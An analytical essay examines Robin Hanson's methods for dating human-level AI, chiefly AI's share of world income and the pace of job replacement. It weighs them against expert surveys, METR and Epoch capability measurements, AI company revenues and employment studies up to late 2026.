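The date also depends on the share of work required. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5% then and 60% in ten years. Respondents expected an even chance that machines could do 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the wait. By these answers, machines would be able to do "most" paid tasks by 2028. Hanson's date is late because he requires actual replacement,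 which he expects to be slow, rather than because he sets the share especially high.

AI Impacts ran the researcher survey again in 2024, and its *FAQ* on methods listed the results as "coming soon". Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a newer poll, from April and May 2026, that used a different panel and a stricter definition of AGI. The poll also defined AGI by ability, as a commercial system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

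The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Experts put three-quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, so the overall chance by then is roughly 60%. It therefore reaches 50% sometime in the 2050s or early 2060s. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave earlier dates, mostly in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

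### Hard cases

Some awkward cases show how far apart the tests can be.

| Case | Benchmark test | Ability test | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes every exam and employment does not change | Passed | Unclear | Not passed |
| The law reserves for people most work that machines could do | Passed | Passed | Not passed |
| People leave work because they are rich or retired | No effect | No effect | No effect, if measured by tasks |
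| Laboratories automate AI research before anything else | Probably passed in that field | Passed for one occupation | Not passed |

Exams work fairly well for people because someone who can pass one usually has many other abilities that the examiner never checks. A model can pass without those abilities, so a good exam result, such as GPT-4's in Caplan's economics course, does not show that the model could do an economist's job. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave the best available systems three tasks from his own work. One system built a working website for an economic model, but many of the numbers were wrong. Another wrote an article, but even after sending the system about forty comments, Ho would rather have rewritten the article from scratch. A third, asked to copy a finished article onto a publishing site, made up the footnotes.

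Ho thought there was an even chance that AI could do all three by about early 2029, but he did not expect to lose his job then. As machines take over some tasks, people spend more time on the others. If a model could write better questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Predicting when a job will be automated from when a machine can do a list of its tasks therefore tends to give too early a date.

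Legal barriers create the opposite error. Suppose machines could diagnose patients, argue cases and teach children better than people, but the law required a licensed person in each role. Anyone using the replacement test would have to say that AGI had not arrived, and might have to keep saying so until the law changed. That seems wrong as a claim about what machines can do, though it is a good answer for a lawyer who wants to know whether her income is at risk.

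Whether rich and retired people count as replaced by machines depends on the measure. If the measure is the share of a base year's paid work that machines now do, people who retire on their savings lower employment without raising that share. A forecaster who looked only at the number of people with jobs would mistake the effects of an ageing or wealthy population for automation.

A drawback of measuring by tasks is that a collection of specialised programs could take over most of the jobs of 2026 without any of the programs being AGI. In 1800 most people worked on the land. Machines that nobody would call AGI have since taken over most of that work, and people moved to other jobs. Hanson was aware of this. When he described the income milestone to the Future of Life Institute, he said that his projection was mostly about relatively specialised systems and had not yet brought in AGI at all.

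AI research is the most important of these cases, and it has been partly automated. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a rival company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained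 most of the increase. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

AI researchers are such a small part of the workforce that automating all of them would hardly change the share of jobs replaced. Many people in the field also did not expect AI research to be automated early. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automatable, computing and mathematical jobs were the most common answer.

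Hanson could reply that better AI from one laboratory would soon spread to other firms and show up in the job figures. He may be right, but his reply assumes the slow takeoff he already expects. Job figures would give almost no warning of a fast takeoff, so the replacement test is useful as a warning mainly if takeoff is slow.

### The debate with Liron Shapira

Hanson defended his choice of measure in July 2024, in a two-hour debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks people are close to building an AI they cannot control. Hanson extrapolated from the rate at which machines were taking over human jobs and concluded that AGI could be a century away. Shapira preferred to track what he called optimization power, the ability to choose actions that bring about a narrowly specified result. He wanted to know how many domains AI had entered and how good it was in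 each.

Shapira conceded that self-driving cars might not have put many drivers out of work, but he saw rapid progress because they were handling more and more unusual situations and, he believed, were already much safer than human drivers in San Francisco. By Hanson's measure, there had still been very little progress.

They also disagreed about whether optimization power was a real quantity that could be measured. Hanson thought people became powerful by copying and accumulating innovations through culture, and that economies grow as innovations spread. He did not think of intelligence as a single quantity that developers could increase inside one machine. Shapira later replied that the program AlphaZero had reached a superhuman level at chess from the rules alone, though someone in 1970 might have argued that people play well because they study one another's games and books. This is a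 good reply to the claim that skill requires an accumulated culture, but it does not answer Hanson's other point about chess, that people learned very little about the economy from mastering the game.

Hanson thought that people would be able to adjust once job displacement began to pick up. Shapira's most effective argument was that by then it would be too late. He compared people to a species of tiger during the Industrial Revolution. If the tigers had waited for factories before reacting, they would have had a few decades to adapt, while their genes needed hundreds of thousands of years.

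Anyone can count jobs, but jobs change late. Optimization power may change early, but Shapira had no unit for it, so two observers could disagree about how much of it a model had. METR first published its time horizons, perhaps the closest thing to a measured version of Shapira's idea, in March 2025, eight months after the debate.

### A clear signal that comes late

The main objection to Hanson's test is that job replacement is a late indicator. Once a machine can do the work, employers still have to notice, try it out and reorganise around it before anyone loses a job, and statisticians need more time to collect the figures. This delay matters more the faster the machines improve. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would be able to handle tasks ten times as long after one year, and about a thousand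 times as long after three. An indicator that ran three years late would then show the effects of models much less capable than the current ones.

Hanson had answered a version of this objection in November 2022, when Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute asked him how to measure progress towards dangerous AI. He accepted that indirect measures are useful because they "can give earlier warnings", but said that they usually predict a later change in a more direct measure, which will be clearer when it comes. Docker asked whether waiting for the direct measure risked complacency. Hanson replied that early preparation is often wasted. He gave the example of cars, saying that nobody could have known they needed brakes, rather than large inflatable bubbles on the front, before having some idea of what a car was. He said a worried society could put money into a fund and spend it once the problem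 became concrete.

Hanson is right about the quality of the evidence. Anyone who had treated GDPval as a forecast of mass unemployment would have raised a false alarm. But the objection is about when to act, and a weak warning several years ahead can be more useful than a clear one when mass unemployment arrives. His idea of a fund partly supports this objection, since somebody has to decide to start saving before the direct measure has moved.

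The reply also assumes that the direct measure will move gradually. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how models performed on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks that a language model could in principle handle. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most text-based tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030, at a quality that is just about sufficient. They found that performance was rising broadly across tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of them.

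That supports the case for slow takeoff in ability, but it is weaker evidence that automation of jobs will be gradual. Many tasks need a machine that is nearly always right. If a job consists of twenty tasks that each succeed independently 88% of the time, a machine will complete all twenty without a mistake only about 8% of the time. At 97%, it will do so 54% of the time. Real tasks are not independent, and people can correct mistakes, but a steady rise in ability could still replace very few workers for years and then a great many. This would look much like the flood of automation that Hanson described in 2008. In that case, job figures would lag behind ability and then change quickly.

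### Tests and real work in late 2026

By November 2026 models were doing very well on work with checkable answers and noticeably worse on the rest. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on hard, largely software tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

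The models were weaker at work that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend in horizons is clearly upward, but single estimates are too uncertain to rely on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model had reached 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, quite close to her original forecast, although it had changed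 the set of tasks in between.

Epoch AI tried to avoid the usual problems with benchmarks by giving models its own staff's work and grading the results by hand. In October the two leading models scored 65% on average. In November Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This is good evidence for Hanson's complaint, since two models with similar benchmark scores differed a great deal at real work. But 82% is far above what his long timeline would have led most readers to expect by 2026.

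OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to its September announcement, reported that its agents finished 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the complex code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some used as much as $23,000 a day. A laboratory may spend $600,000 a year to speed up a very well-paid researcher, but hardly any other employer would, so even if the agents succeeded completely at OpenAI, they would not yet meet the cost condition for most jobs.

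The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 22 years, until about 2045, to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. In May 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Milestone* page that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mowshowitz reported in November that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Since the researchers' forecast for theorems was almost two decades too late, their forecasts for occupations may well be too late as well. The error for occupations is probably smaller, though, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and most employers have no such way of checking the work they pay for.

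## AI's share of world income and the 2150 forecast

Hanson bases his 2150 forecast on how little of the world's income goes to AI. The magazine Return asked six people for the year by which they saw an even chance that a machine would "match or exceed most humans in every learning, reasoning, or intellectual domain". In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson replied that the world economy pays far more for people's contributions than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, so his median date for human-level AI was roughly 2150. He was very uncertain about the date, but he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come in the next thirty years and was happy to bet on that.

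Hanson probably wrote this in 2022, so the 2150 forecast seems to be slightly older than ChatGPT, and his thirty years run to about 2052. The copy on Blaze Media's site has no date, but he named GPT-3 and DALL-E as the demos then in the news and did not mention ChatGPT. Another of the six respondents, a pseudonymous machine learning researcher called roon, expected AGI "for the real world" in 2037 and described that as perhaps fifteen years off. The same researcher expected AGI in the digital world in 2027, more than a century before Hanson's date of 2150.

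Set out in steps, Hanson's argument is:

1. The amount people pay for AI shows how much of the economy's work it does.
2. That amount has long been a tiny fraction of world income, and the fraction has risen very slowly.
3. It will go on rising at something like the same pace.
4. Human-level AI would take a large fraction of world income.
5. So human-level AI is a long way off.

Even if all of this is right, a median of 2150 does not rule out an early arrival. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, a 50% chance over 128 years would mean about a 15% chance in the first thirty. Hanson can be more confident that arrival won't be early only because he assumes that progress comes in many small steps.

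Hanson also reached a distant date by extrapolating from researchers' progress in their own subfields. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) describes the informal survey he used, which he had been running since 2012. Most respondents thought that in twenty years their subfield had covered less than a tenth of the distance to human level. Only one, in the slowest-moving subfield, had seen progress speed up. At a tenth every twenty years, the remaining nine-tenths would take 180 years. But the survey is weak evidence about how far these subfields still have to go in 2026, because it was small and deep learning had only begun to change most of them when AI Impacts published its summary.

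### What counts as AI income

The AI income share is a simple fraction:

AI income share = (income paid for the contribution of AI systems) / (total world income)

The denominator is fairly easy to measure, since world income equals world output, or roughly $120 trillion a year in 2026. Hanson did not explain how to measure the numerator, AI's income. AI runs on computers, and computers are machines, so his categories are nested. When a firm rents chips to run a language model, the rent could count as pay for AI or as pay for computers. AI's share is much smaller if it includes only what is left after paying for the hardware.

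Adding up company sales also counts some of the money more than once. Suppose a customer pays an AI firm $10. The AI firm pays a cloud company $6 of that to run the model, and the cloud company spends $4 of the $6 on chips. The three firms report total sales of $20, but there is only the customer's $10 of income to divide. The distortion is larger during an investment boom, because a chip sold this year may serve customers for several years. Chip sales then mostly reflect what investors expect AI to earn later.

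Other uses of AI hardly appear in sales figures. Someone who uses a free chatbot adds to AI income only if an advertiser pays for their attention. A software company that adds an AI assistant to its product without raising the price earns nothing that an outsider could identify as AI income. OpenAI's researchers use AI worth thousands of dollars a day at list prices, but no customer pays for it.

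Falling prices are the most serious problem with this measure. If the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy ten times as many, AI does ten times as much work for the same income. Hanson himself expects prices to fall a long way. In *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, a 2026 Info-Tech interview with the podcast host Geoff Nielsen, he predicted that competition among many suppliers would make AI widely available and push its price down to the cost of supplying one more unit, and that investors in Anthropic and OpenAI would lose their money. If he is right, AI could take over a good deal of human work while its share of income stayed low, which would falsely reassure anyone watching that share.

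He can reasonably reply that if machines could replace most workers, firms would want far more of them than anyone could quickly build, and the owners of the chips and data centers would earn a great deal even if the models' developers did not. But this argument holds only if the measure includes income from hardware. Under the narrower definition, AI could in principle do most of the world's work while accounting for almost no measured income.

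A share of 50% is a sensible threshold for a world in which machines have replaced people. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, estimates that about 60% of income goes to wages and the other 30–40% to the owners of machines, land and companies. AI income goes to owners, so AI's share could never reach half if AI displaced only other machines. If other property still earned 30%, an AI share of 50% would leave 20% for wages. Wages still take most income after all the automation since the Industrial Revolution, which the interview describes as very surprising and which favors Hanson's caution.

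### Growth matters more than the level

Hanson mentioned both that the AI share was low and that it was rising slowly. For a forecast, the second fact is much more important. If AI income grows *g* times as fast as the economy each year (so *g* = 1.15 means that it outgrows the economy by 15%), then

share after *t* years = (share now) × *gᵗ*

and the wait until the share reaches some target is

*t* = ln(target / share now) / ln *g*

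AI's share of world income has to grow 500-fold to rise from 0.1% to 50%. That takes about 45 years if the share grows 15% a year, and less than six years if it triples every year.

| Yearly growth of AI income relative to the economy | Years to 50% from 0.01% | Years to 50% from 0.1% | Years to 50% from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61 | 44 | 28 |
| 50% | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 200% (tripling) | 8 | 6 | 4 |

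If the starting share is ten times smaller, the date comes about sixteen years later at the slowest growth rate in the table and only two years later at the fastest. A forecaster who knows the starting share to within a factor of ten but has no idea of the growth rate therefore knows very little about the date.

By the same formula, AI income must outgrow the economy by an average of 5% to 7% a year if its share of world income was between 0.01% and 0.1% in 2022 and reaches 50% in 2150. The argument gives Hanson's date only if "very slowly" means roughly this rate.

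The growth rates in the 45-year and six-year examples need not last. Slow growth could speed up in a flood of automation like the one Hanson described in 2008. Tripling has to stop because no share can pass 100%, and it would probably slow long before that, since the most eager customers buy first, data centers and power stations take years to build, and the tasks left to people often become more valuable as machines take over others, which keeps wages up.

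One of the guests on *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, said that AI has automated so little of the economy that extending the trend, as Hanson likes to do, would put full automation centuries away. The guest distrusted that method, but also distrusted the forecasts of short timelines that people get by extending other trends. Forecasters can also use AI income to argue for an earlier date. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* uses AI revenue as one of its anchors for estimating how much computing power fully automating coding would require. Hanson stressed that the revenue was small, but a model of this kind depends on how quickly it grows.

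Faster growth in AI's share would also leave people less warning. Hanson wrote in his answer to Return that the time to worry about AI displacing people would come once the share was high. If the share grew 15% a year, it would take 28 years to climb from 1% to 50%, which is plenty of time to worry. If it tripled each year, the same climb would take less than four years.

In the same answer he repeated his 2008 expectation that growth would accelerate sharply once factories could make workers. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, so he thought the whole economy might then double every few months. He thought the first five years of this would change the world more than the previous three hundred had. Steady growth in AI's share now would therefore be a poor guide to how fast the last part of the change would happen.

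### What AI firms earned by late 2026

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. This figure is a 12-month sales pace rather than the revenue earned over the past year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI calculates it by adding income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products. Such figures can mislead. Share prices fell that October when investors learned that the company's pace was well below what they had believed, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

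Anthropic's $16.3 billion is revenue over a reporting period, so it has to be converted to an annual pace before it can be added to OpenAI's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, took the figure from the prospectus that the company filed before selling shares to the public, which also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion. The revenue comes to $16 billion a year if the period was twelve months and $33 billion if it was six. A fast-growing firm would also be selling at a higher pace by the end of the period than its average for the period.

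| Firm | Amount | Kind of figure | Share of $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | about $33 billion | Annualized pace, worked back from 50% growth | 0.03% |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Annualized pace | 0.04% |
| Anthropic, prospectus of October 2026 | $16.3 billion | Revenue earned over a period | 0.014% if a year, 0.027% if six months |

Together the two firms were taking roughly 0.05% to 0.1% of world income, or a little more if Anthropic was growing very quickly. The total for the whole industry is much harder to estimate, because Google and Microsoft sell AI inside search, advertising and office software, and part of what cloud companies earn from AI is rent that OpenAI and Anthropic pay them. But even if customers paid other suppliers four times as much as they paid these two, AI's share would be only about half a percent. Hanson's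 statement that the share is very low was true in 2022 and remained true in late 2026.

His statement that AI's share of world income is rising very slowly was wrong. Suppose OpenAI was selling $1 billion a year when it released ChatGPT, a generous assumption, since ChatGPT was free at launch. To reach $50 billion four years later, its sales had to multiply by about 2.7 each year. World output grows by only a few percent a year, so OpenAI's share of it more than doubled each year on average, and grew faster if sales started below $1 billion. That is far closer to the tripling example than to the 5% to 7% a year that the 2150 forecast requires.

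A defender of Hanson could object that the 2022 starting point is too low. Companies were already using machine learning to rank search results and choose advertisements, and they earned a lot of money from it that nobody reported as AI income. Counting that money would raise the 2022 figure and lower the growth since then. This is a good objection, but it also means that the share was never as low as Hanson thought.

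The recent figures are more mixed. Landymore reported that OpenAI grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would be a fivefold increase if it continued for a year. Then its annualized revenue hardly changed for two months and was 20% below what the company had hoped for. People at OpenAI blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and customers who had not increased their spending. Two flat months at one company show how abruptly growth can stop, but they are not much evidence about the whole industry, especially as Anthropic was doing better with business customers.

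Investors are also paying for a large part of the service. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter. A pace of $50 billion a year in revenue is $12.5 billion a quarter, so the company was spending at least twice what its customers paid. To cover its costs, it would need higher prices or cheaper computing, and higher prices would drive away some customers.

### Hanson's forecast for AI revenue

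In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson gave a forecast that sits awkwardly with his older argument. He expected spending on software to triple, with 20% of it going to AI companies, perhaps mostly for hardware. Software would supply about half of all AI revenue. If the world now spends *S* on software, AI revenue would therefore come to

2 × 0.20 × 3*S* = 1.2*S*

which is more than the entire software industry earns today. He compared the effect on the economy to that of the internet, or something a bit bigger. The world economy has been doubling about every twenty years, and he argued that it takes an invention of about that size in each period just to keep up the pace.

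If the world spends about $1 trillion a year on software and the tripling takes ten years, AI revenue would reach $1.2 trillion in an economy of about $170 trillion, or 0.7% of world income. Hanson mentioned a ten-year period when he discussed how disruptive the tripling would be. To rise from 0.1% to 0.7% in that time, AI revenue would have to outgrow the economy by about 21% a year. If it continued to outgrow the economy at that rate, it would reach half of world income 22 years later, around 2058.

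Hanson does not expect fast growth in AI income to continue. He told Nielsen that most ordinary people's jobs were not under threat, and that AI did best at constructing things that must fit exact, well-defined rules. Software is the largest such field. Mathematics is similar, but as an industry it is so small that he thought it hardly mattered by comparison, so the remarkable proofs of 2026 count for almost nothing on his measure. In 2022 he argued that AI income was growing slowly. By 2026 he expected it to grow quickly for a while, then stop growing once AI had transformed software.

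That is a different claim, and the low AI share doesn't support it. It depends on whether the rest of the economy has enough work that suits current AI. roon had also predicted that AI would pay off first in software, because programmers are expensive and work mostly with text, while it might be a long time before AI made economic sense for undersea welding. The two agreed fairly well about where AI would start, but disagreed about how soon it would spread to other work.

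### The innovation pause

About a year after ChatGPT appeared, Hanson wrote that an "innovation pause" might delay human-level AI until much later than 2150. He argued that population will soon start to fall and that technical progress will nearly halt for a long period as a result.

The Overcoming Bias post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* started from the rule that the world innovates at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy. The post expected this rule to hold because firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation in other ways without much success. The economy had doubled about every 24 years since 1980. But fertility is falling, and the post guessed that population would peak in about thirty years and then decline. The economy would shrink with it, and innovation would "grind to a halt" until well after fertility rose again, plausibly many centuries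 later.

He then asked how much innovation the world would get before that. In his model the economy grows for thirty more years, doubling every *D* years, and then switches abruptly to shrinking, halving every *H* years. A shrinking economy produces only a finite total even over an infinite future. Taking output at the peak as 1 per year, that total is *H* / ln 2. An economy that kept growing would produce (*D* / ln 2)(2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) in *T* years. Setting the two equal gives

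*T* = *D* log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

So the whole of the long decline is worth only *T* more years of innovation at the familiar pace. With *D* = 23.9 and the thirty years of growth added, the results are:

| Average births per woman | Time for population to halve | Innovation still to come, in years at the familiar pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 |

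(His birth figures are slightly inconsistent. With the replacement rate that the first two rows imply, about 2.1 births, population would halve in 120 years at a fertility of about 1.77.)

From these numbers Hanson concluded that the world could expect less than roughly sixty to ninety more years' worth of innovation. He repeated the range on the Cognitive Revolution podcast in February 2024, where the episode notes list a segment on achieving full human-level AI "in the next 60-90 years". The range is a deadline, which Hanson thought would be "quite a challenge" to meet, and not a new forecast that AI will arrive between about 2084 and 2114, well before 2150. He also warned in the post that he meant the equivalent of years in a world that grows as ours has, not calendar years. In the middle case, the world would have only about 64 such years of innovation between 2024 and 2150.

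Hanson did not mention population in his answer to Return, but the pause changes his 2150 forecast if he was assuming that innovation would continue at its familiar pace. His median would then require about 126 more years of innovation at that pace, counting from 2024, and the model allows at most 92. On those assumptions, human-level AI would more likely than not arrive after 2150, once population and innovation had recovered. The forecast would give some chance of AI before the pause, some chance several centuries later, and little in between.

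Hanson himself noted that the main way out is for machines to replace the missing people, which would let growth continue if human-level AI becomes cheap enough before the economy has fallen too far. He concluded that policies to slow AI make that deadline harder to meet.

The model's weakest part is its use of population as a stand-in for the economy. A population that halves every sixty years shrinks by about 1.15% a year, so the economy would not shrink if output per person grew slightly faster than that. Hanson accepted that output might at first fall more slowly than population, but he expected it to fall faster later, as the economy lost the advantages of scale. If the economy instead stayed level after the peak, his own rule would give another 47 years' worth of innovation in the first century, with no final limit. Human-level AI would come late, but its arrival would not depend on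 population rising again.

One commenter argued that innovation has historically made population growth possible more than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation even with a tenth of today's population. Hanson's remark about the failure of past efforts is a partial answer, though those efforts were mostly attempts to help one firm or region. Another reader, commenting on Overcoming Bias, thought productivity would keep rising, but more slowly. That also happens in Hanson's model, but the later gains become so small that their total is limited.

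Another difficulty is that AI below human level could raise the amount of research each person does. By late 2026, it was already finishing a substantial share of small research tasks at OpenAI. If this spreads to other fields, innovation will depend less on the number of people, and population decline will matter less. Hanson's model omits this effect, a serious flaw in a forecast of AI, because it treats AI as either able to replace people or irrelevant to the deadline.

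### Brain emulation and the later dates

Hanson thought human-level AI might come from brain emulation rather than language models. In his answer to Return, he guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" to get there first. Emulation would require very detailed brain scans, good models of brain cells and enormous computers, but not an understanding of how intelligence works. He told Nielsen that, over the few years to 2026, he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the world of his book on emulations, *The Age of Em*, would take longer to arrive than he had hoped. He still saw a "substantial chance" that an emulation would be the first human-level AI.

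AI's share of world income would give no warning of brain emulations. A weak language model can still write a letter that someone will pay for, but an incomplete emulation does nothing useful. Emulations would earn nothing until they worked, and might then compete with almost every worker at once. So a low AI share cannot be what made Hanson pretty sure that human-level AI was more than thirty years off. For emulations he needs separate evidence about scanning, cell models and computers, and in 2008 he used trends in such technology to estimate that they would arrive between 2028 and 2068. Much of that range falls inside the thirty years that he later ruled out. Language models have improved enormously since he made the guess and already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so it is hard to see why emulation should still be considered the most likely route to human-level AI.

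Hanson's statements about the date have otherwise changed surprisingly little in almost three decades:

| When | What he expected |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Roughly another century and a half, which gives about 2148 |
| 2019 | At least a century, perhaps several |
| About 2022 | A median of 2150, and probably nothing before about 2052 |
| About 2024 | Sixty to ninety years' worth of innovation before a pause of centuries |
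| 2026 | Probably not in this boom, but possibly in another one in thirty years |

In 2026, Hanson told Nielsen that he did not think the present boom would be the last. He granted that any boom could be the last, and that people might this time find ways to make AI much more widely useful than he expected, but said "my bet is no." He added that the next boom, in about thirty years, might bring full human-level replacement. That would be around 2056, almost a century before his old median, though he offered it as a possibility and did not call it his best guess.

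In the same interview, he said he expected population decline to start slowing growth after about twenty years. On that schedule, the next boom would arrive when innovation was already weakening. If that boom also fell short, the following one would come around 2086, well into the decline. The world might then have to wait several centuries for another chance.

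## Employment and productivity since ChatGPT

Whatever AI firms earn, Hanson would expect machines that were about to replace most workers to be replacing some of them already. The argument goes like this:

1. Large changes in automation grow out of smaller ones.
2. So if language models were close to replacing most workers, they would already be replacing a noticeable number.
3. That would lower employment or wages in the affected jobs, or raise output per worker.
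4. The statistics show little of any of these.
5. So language models are not close to replacing most workers.

Most of the dispute is about the first step. In *Automation*, an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson gave it as the reason for his own research and wrote that most revolutions "grow from precursor trends".

### The Scholl-Hanson study

The study of American jobs that Hanson described to the Future of Life Institute in 2022 looked for such trends. He did it with Keller Scholl, then at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports of how automated a job was, covering 832 kinds of American job between 1999 and 2019. The reports came from O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. The study therefore measured automation by expert judgment, not by counting machines or hours saved.

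They then asked what predicted it. Pay, employment and two published scores of how vulnerable each job was to automation explained about 15% of the variation between jobs. The 25 most useful O*NET features explained about 55%, and adding pay, employment and the vulnerability scores improved this little. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Another was how important it is to repeat the same tasks, and both are typical of traditional machinery. These predictors had not changed in two decades. In a later post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson argued that this mattered because a new kind of automation should have changed which jobs machines took over, as well as how many.

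Jobs had become more suitable for automation, by enough to predict that the average reported level of automation would rise by about a third of a standard deviation, but that level did not change significantly. Hanson conceded that drifting standards might explain this. Experts who see better machines everywhere may require more automation before they call a job highly automated. In that case, automation could have increased greatly without a rise in the reported level.

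Scholl and Hanson tested whether more automation changed a job's pay or employment. Only one of their six terms was significant, and it linked more automation to higher employment. They concluded that workers "have little to fear if such a revolution does come". That conclusion doesn't follow, because they had found no broad rise in automation and so couldn't observe what one does to pay. In Hanson's own 2008 model, wages could be too low to live on.

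The data also end three years before ChatGPT. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to the later post saying Scholl had told him that five more years of data did not change the results much, but he gave no figures. The original sample has fewer than two reports per job over twenty years, so data of this kind could be slow to show a change that began in late 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics provides separate support for the result for the earlier period. It examined employment in occupations that writers on automation often cite and found little sign that job losses had accelerated since 1999.

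### Total employment

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University ran a similar test, measuring how much the mix of occupations in the United States changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Writing for Brookings, they reasoned that if AI "were automating jobs at scale", fewer people would be working in the jobs at greatest risk, but they found broad stability. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had sped up before AI was widespread. In a later analysis, summarized in Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, the Budget Lab still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

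This is good evidence that AI was not automating jobs on a large scale. Hanson's claim is about the future, so it also depends on the premise about precursor trends.

Other counts look worse. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, calculated that the country had 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if they had kept growing at their 2005 to 2019 rate. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers warned that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. Their method also assumes that office work would have kept growing at its old rate without AI, which nobody can check.

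Monthly totals are even harder to interpret. In *Revelio Public Labor Statistics Reports US Economy Adds 38k Jobs in November* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs estimated that American employers added 38,000 jobs that month. That is very few for an economy with more than 150 million jobs, but hiring can slow for many reasons.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Total national employment can stay steady while a small group loses many jobs. If young people in office jobs exposed to AI made up 3% of all workers, for example, a 19% fall in their employment would lower total employment by less than 0.6%.

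The 19% comes from the best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. Occupations are sorted into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors saw no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group.

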